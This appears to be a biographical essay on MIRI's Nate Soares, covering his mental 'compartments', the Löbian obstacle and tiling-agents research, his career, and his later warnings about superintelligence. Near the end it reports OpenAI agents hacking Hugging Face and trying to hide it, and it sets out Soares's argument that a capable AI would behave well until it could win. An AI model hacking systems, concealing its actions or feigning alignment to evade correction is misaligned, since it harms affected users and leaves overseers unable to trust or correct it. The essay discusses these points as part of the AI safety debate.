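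Soares kept certain beliefs in mental "compartments", where he could act on them without accepting them overall. He thought it moderately probable that he could eventually understand any idea another person had understood, but when he was out of his depth he treated this as certain. While studying, he also told himself that his willpower never ran out, although he believed that it did. He may have been wrong about which of these two beliefs was false. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs et al., 2021) examined whether self-control runs down with use, in experiments at 36 laboratories, and found almost no effect.

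His most extreme technique was to make himself feel certain of something he consciously rejected. He worked best when he felt that dangerous AI was exactly 15 years away. On reflection, he believed that dangerous AI was one possibility among many, on a timescale of decades, and that MIRI's research might not matter.

He defended the deception as an aid to specialization. If one of ten problems deserves 30% of the world's effort, it is better for 30% of researchers to work on it full time than for everyone to give it 30% of their time. But a researcher who is intuitively aware of the other nine will be tempted to divide their effort. The false deadline kept Soares on one problem. He warned that the technique could cause guilt and intense stress, and did not recommend it to others.

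The argument for specialization is sound, but it doesn't require a lie. Surgeons specialize without believing that the disease they treat is the only one. The lie also interferes with later judgement. Soares had spent months trying to assess AI risk without bias, and then trained his intuition to give one answer whatever the evidence. He was confident that he could undo this if he needed to, but a person who has fooled himself would struggle to tell whether he had succeeded. AI's progress since 2014 could explain his much shorter timescale today without the old deadline, but his self-deception made his sense of urgency weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

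Soares has since disclaimed the post. In a note at the top, he writes that his past self lacked the skill to take the good and leave the bad, and that readers can get every benefit the post describes without compromising their grasp of the truth.

Soares's later advice rests on what he called loyalty to oneself. He compared the parts of his mind to the customers in *It's a Wonderful Life* who rush to withdraw their savings from George Bailey's bank. Bailey pays the first man everything he asks for, and the people behind him, seeing this, begin to ask for less. When some part of Soares demanded two weeks off, he was prepared to grant the full two weeks, but he asked what it really needed, and the answer was often fifteen minutes. He cautioned that talk of scarce resources might be exactly wrong for some people. The method also depends on honest answers about how much rest he needs, which someone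 convinced that the world has 15 years left is unlikely to give.

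## From Google engineer to MIRI researcher and president, December 2013 to 2026

MIRI held its sixth research workshop from 14 to 20 December 2013, starting two days after Soares finished his eighteen weeks of study. MIRI had invited him for two days, with more to follow if those went well. MIRI (2013) had announced in July that the workshop would cover the use of probability in logic and the "Löbian obstacle", its name for the trouble that Löb's theorem causes for an AI that has to trust its successor.

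Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, illustrated the probability problem in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. Suppose a property turns out to hold for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100. A sensible reasoner should then be about 90% sure that it holds for a particular number in that range that is too hard to check. The best earlier proposal for assigning such probabilities failed this test.

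Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear, even as drafts, so this time the participants wrote theirs up during the workshop or in the days just after. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists seven short reports, including Soares's "Fallenstein's Monster", which is about the Löbian obstacle.

### Why a proof system can't vouch for itself

Suppose a program, the parent, controls the gates of a dam and opens a gate only after proving in a formal system T that the town downstream will stay dry. Its owners have a faster program, the child, which follows the same rule and also uses T. They want the parent to hand over control only if it can prove that the child is safe.

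The parent can read the child's code and prove this much:

If the child opens a gate, then T proves that opening it is safe.

But it needs to prove this:

If the child opens a gate, then opening it is safe.

To get from one to the other, the parent would have to trust T's proofs in general, which Löb's theorem forbids. In symbols, with □φ for "T proves φ", the theorem for any T strong enough to do arithmetic and reason about its own proofs is:

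If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. T can prove that L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By the definition of L, T can show that if L is provable, then so is □L → φ.
2. T can also show that if L is provable, then so is □L, because T can check proofs.
3. Putting these together, T proves □L → □φ.
4. By the assumption, T therefore proves □L → φ.
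5. That is just what L says, so T proves L. It can then prove □L as well, and φ follows from step 4.

At the dam, the parent would have to prove in advance that each of the child's decisions, such as opening gate 3 at noon tomorrow, is safe, and then there would be little point in having a faster child. Adding an axiom to T that all its proofs are sound doesn't work either, because T would then prove every φ, including 0 = 1.

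Giving the parent a stronger system than the child works for only a finite number of handovers. Let T+1 be T with an added axiom that T's proofs are sound, let T+2 be T+1 with the same kind of axiom about T+1, and so on. A parent using T+10 can approve a child using T+9, but after ten handovers the program uses plain T and can't approve a successor that also uses T. Starting from an infinite ordinal doesn't help, since any descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

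MIRI calls agents that can keep building successors they trust "tiling agents". Before the workshop, Fallenstein had devised a partial solution called parametric polymorphism. It adds to T a symbol k, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom that if k is above 0, anything the new system proves is true once k − 1 replaces k. If the child proves that the town is safe for k steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps. From outside the system, people can see that k could be a thousand or a billion, so the handovers can continue for as long as people like. The parent never proves that its trust is unlimited, so it avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem.

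The drawback is that every goal has to take the form "stay safe for k steps", and many goals don't. The usual example is an agent that must press a button at some point but may choose when. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed that such an agent can fall into the "procrastination paradox" if it trusts its successors too freely. It reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the button eventually gets pressed, so the button will get pressed and there is no need to press it now. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

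In comments on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a LessWrong post proposing another variant, Soares described what the Monster adds. Fallenstein had found a version of parametric polymorphism, using ordinals, that could handle goals such as doing something eventually and let the agent wait a while before choosing a deadline. For example, an agent that starts counting down from ω + 5, five places past all the finite numbers, can take five steps to reach ω. Its next step must be to a finite number, which can be of any size and becomes its deadline. Some goals were still hard to express, for reasons that Soares connected with the procrastination paradox.

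"Fallenstein's Monster" showed an unpolished form of this technique, which Soares credited to Fallenstein. Soares's clearest contribution was writing it up within days in a form others could use. That was still impressive for someone who had been struggling through his first model theory textbook that autumn.

The research was still going on in 2025, when Payor found in *Working through a small tiling result* that basic tiling seems to work if an agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future instead of trying to prove safety directly. Payor noted that someone had suggested this on LessWrong thirteen years earlier, before Soares had read the Sequences properly.

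### Donating or doing the research

In January 2014 Soares became a MIRI research associate, then an unpaid role for outside collaborators, and kept his job at Google. In the comments on "On saving the world", he said he kept the job because his salary paid for donations, he was unsure that his research was worth more than his money, and MIRI could support only a few researchers. Effective altruists call working to fund donations "earning to give".

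Whether he was right depends on what his money would have bought. Suppose he could donate half of a researcher's salary each year. If he joined MIRI instead, it would lose that donation and pay him a full salary, so he would have to contribute as much as one and a half of the researchers it could otherwise hire. But if MIRI had the money and couldn't find anyone else suitable, he would only have to be better than leaving the position unfilled.

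MIRI seems to have been closer to the second situation than Soares thought. In a June 2015 Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that MIRI had sent several donors the previous year to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which needed money much more. He said MIRI was then short of talent, but he expected it to be short of money again by the end of the year. He still valued small donors, and estimated that ten people giving as much as MIRI's most generous earners would match the Thiel Foundation, one of its large funders.

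His doubt about the research was reasonable too. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion that October in which Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether the mathematics was likely to have a direct effect on how AI turns out. Yudkowsky answered that he had never had much hope of walking up to some random AI project thirty years later and making it safe with a set of results. Karnofsky thought MIRI had a second aim of attracting the right community of people. Soares is good evidence that the mathematics served this aim, since it drew him to MIRI and he was running the organization less than eighteen months after his first workshop. It was much harder to tell whether the mathematics would ever make an AI safer.

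On 1 April 2014 Soares left Google and joined MIRI full time. He doesn't appear to have explained publicly what changed in those three months. He may have decided that his research was worth more than he had feared, or MIRI may have found it could afford him. Both guesses fit what he later wrote about money and talent, but neither has direct support.

### Twelve papers and a new job

By his own count, Soares worked on twelve papers in his first year and was the primary author of nine. Some were short technical reports. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) translated a proof he had developed with Fallenstein into the language of causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what. This simplified the conditions under which one kind of agent, a "meliorizer", could build a successor like itself. A meliorizer takes the first plan it finds that beats its fallback, rather than looking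 for the best plan. The number of papers shows that Soares could produce work steadily, though it is a poor measure of progress on a problem this far from any application.

At the end of 2014, he and Fallenstein published a technical agenda setting out what MIRI should work on, later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It has about five pages on designing a highly reliable agent, one on designing an agent that tolerates its makers' errors, and two on specifying values. The part on reliable agents includes "Vingean reflection", which is reasoning about an agent cleverer than oneself. The parent and child in the dam example fall under this topic.

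Soares liked to explain the first of these tasks with diamonds. He told his questioners in 2015 that even with unlimited computing power, he wouldn't know how to program a machine to reliably make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is much easier to define than human welfare, so he thought it made sense to solve the diamond problem first.

His research guide was for students wondering what to learn. He pointed people who already had the skills to the technical agenda.

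On 1 June 2015 Soares succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as MIRI's executive director, taking over a research team of three, with a fourth researcher due in August. Journals had rejected several of MIRI's papers because of what he called their "weird AI motivation", and he wanted closer contact with academics.

That month, one questioner asked Soares how MIRI could make its work relevant without any real AI to test it on. Soares compared this to asking Andrei Kolmogorov, while he was still formalizing probability theory, how he planned to raise the chance that his theory would be useful. Kolmogorov would have said that he was still working out what "chance" meant. Unlike Soares, though, Kolmogorov had plenty of existing practice to check his axioms against, because people had been calculating odds and insurance premiums for centuries.

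Another questioner suggested that mainstream AI might succeed by trial and error, making MIRI's work irrelevant, or that MIRI might publish ideas that helped somebody build a dangerous system. Soares accepted that good theory might bring powerful AI sooner. He said he would rather have ten years, all spent on solid foundations, than twenty years with nineteen spent on hacks and one on patches. More than ten years have passed, and the first questioner's worry looks well founded. Developers build today's leading systems by training large neural networks, and nobody can yet prove much about what such a network will do, let alone what its successor will do.

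### Whether others could follow

Soares went from his first MIRI textbook to a research post in under eight months. By 2019, LessWrong readers were wondering whether someone like the younger Soares could still do the same. One reader found no mathematicians among the hires MIRI had announced since mid-2017. The research workshops had stopped, MIRI kept much of its new research private, and it seemed to want engineers more than mathematicians. Other organizations now worked on AI safety too, and might have hired such a person before MIRI did.

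Newcomers could still try MIRI's research in the summer of 2019. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* invited mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers to a retreat from 9 to 24 August, with several days of research alongside MIRI staff. That was a longer trial than the two days Soares had at first. But *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* later found no sign that MIRI was running internships or its workshops for computer scientists. It also described training for agent foundations as riskier than training for safety work in machine learning. Someone who fails in machine learning safety can use much of that training in a well-paid industry job, while hardly anybody outside the field will pay for agent foundations. Soares already had a job at Google to go back to.

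He also had the less common advantage of writing regularly. He had been reviewing textbooks for strangers on LessWrong for months before anyone at MIRI asked him for a report. In 2019, one reader thought that quite a few people could produce relevant work occasionally, but very few could do it often enough to be worth employing full time. Soares had made a similar point in 2015, when he complained that MIRI was "hurting for researchers who can write fast & well".

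An invitation also mattered because it brought other people's attention. One person who posted about transfinite parametric polymorphism had no academic background and had received little response to an earlier post. Soares typeset the earlier argument, questioned it closely and suggested how to interest MIRI. When the writer got back in touch, Soares and Fallenstein were too busy with papers to study the system in depth. By then the writer had found an error in the ordinal version, which Soares and Fallenstein might have caught in an afternoon at a workshop.

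That job no longer exists at MIRI, which parted ways with its agent foundations researchers in 2024 and put most of its effort into policy and public communication. Someone could still work through the textbooks, but they would need to find a different employer.

### From research to public warning

In 2015 Soares saw two ways humanity could stay safe. Somebody could build an AI that reliably did what people wanted, or countries could coordinate on a very large scale so that they could take their time. He thought both looked hard, but the first seemed slightly more promising. Even then, he named policy and international coordination as the most neglected work on existential risk.

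He later changed his mind about the order. MIRI had begun a new line of research in 2017, and at the end of 2020 it announced that this had largely failed and that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In 2023 Soares became president, and Malo Bourgon took over running the organization as chief executive. In early 2024 MIRI explained that it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time and would try to persuade governments to stop the AI race. Soares was again relying on governments to change, after giving up on reforming them because it would be too slow.

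Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In Gioino's summary, they argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with today's methods will get a machine with goals nobody intended, and that it would almost certainly kill everyone. On a podcast in October 2026, Soares said there was a more than 50% chance that humanity doesn't have another ten years.

This is consistent with his earlier forecast. In 2015 he was 90% confident that AI would arrive in something like 5 to 80 years, barring a global catastrophe, and 2036 is well inside that range. But his new figure combines two claims, that superintelligence will arrive within the decade and that it will kill everyone. If he gives it a 75% chance of arriving by then and a 75% chance of killing everyone if it does, the combined probability is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Someone who gives it the same chance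 of arriving but a 20% chance of killing everyone would get 15%.

Soares compares his confidence to being sure that Magnus Carlsen would beat him at chess without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate. The comparison is fair within limits, but it assumes that the AI would be working against us.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and also worries about AI, disputed that assumption when the book came out. The book draws an analogy with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. MacAskill replied that AI developers, unlike evolution, can test a model in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to expose bad behavior, and correct it in detail during training. They can also partly see inside it and train against a desire for power, which evolution often favored.

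These are real advantages, but developers don't always benefit much from them. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many of them tried to hide what they had done. The incident gave Soares some hope because it let the public see parts of his argument in practice and, as far as anyone knows, did no lasting harm. MacAskill's case is strongest if failures keep happening early and are survivable, so that developers can learn from them. Soares would reply that a machine that could eventually win has every reason to behave well until then. If so, the failures that developers see and fix will come mostly from machines too weak to be the real danger.

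Soares doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He wants countries to treat a rogue superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons, and could imagine supporting air strikes on data centres in Canada if people there had a real chance of building one. Asked what he would do with unlimited money, he said he would buy the supply chain for AI chips and shut it down.
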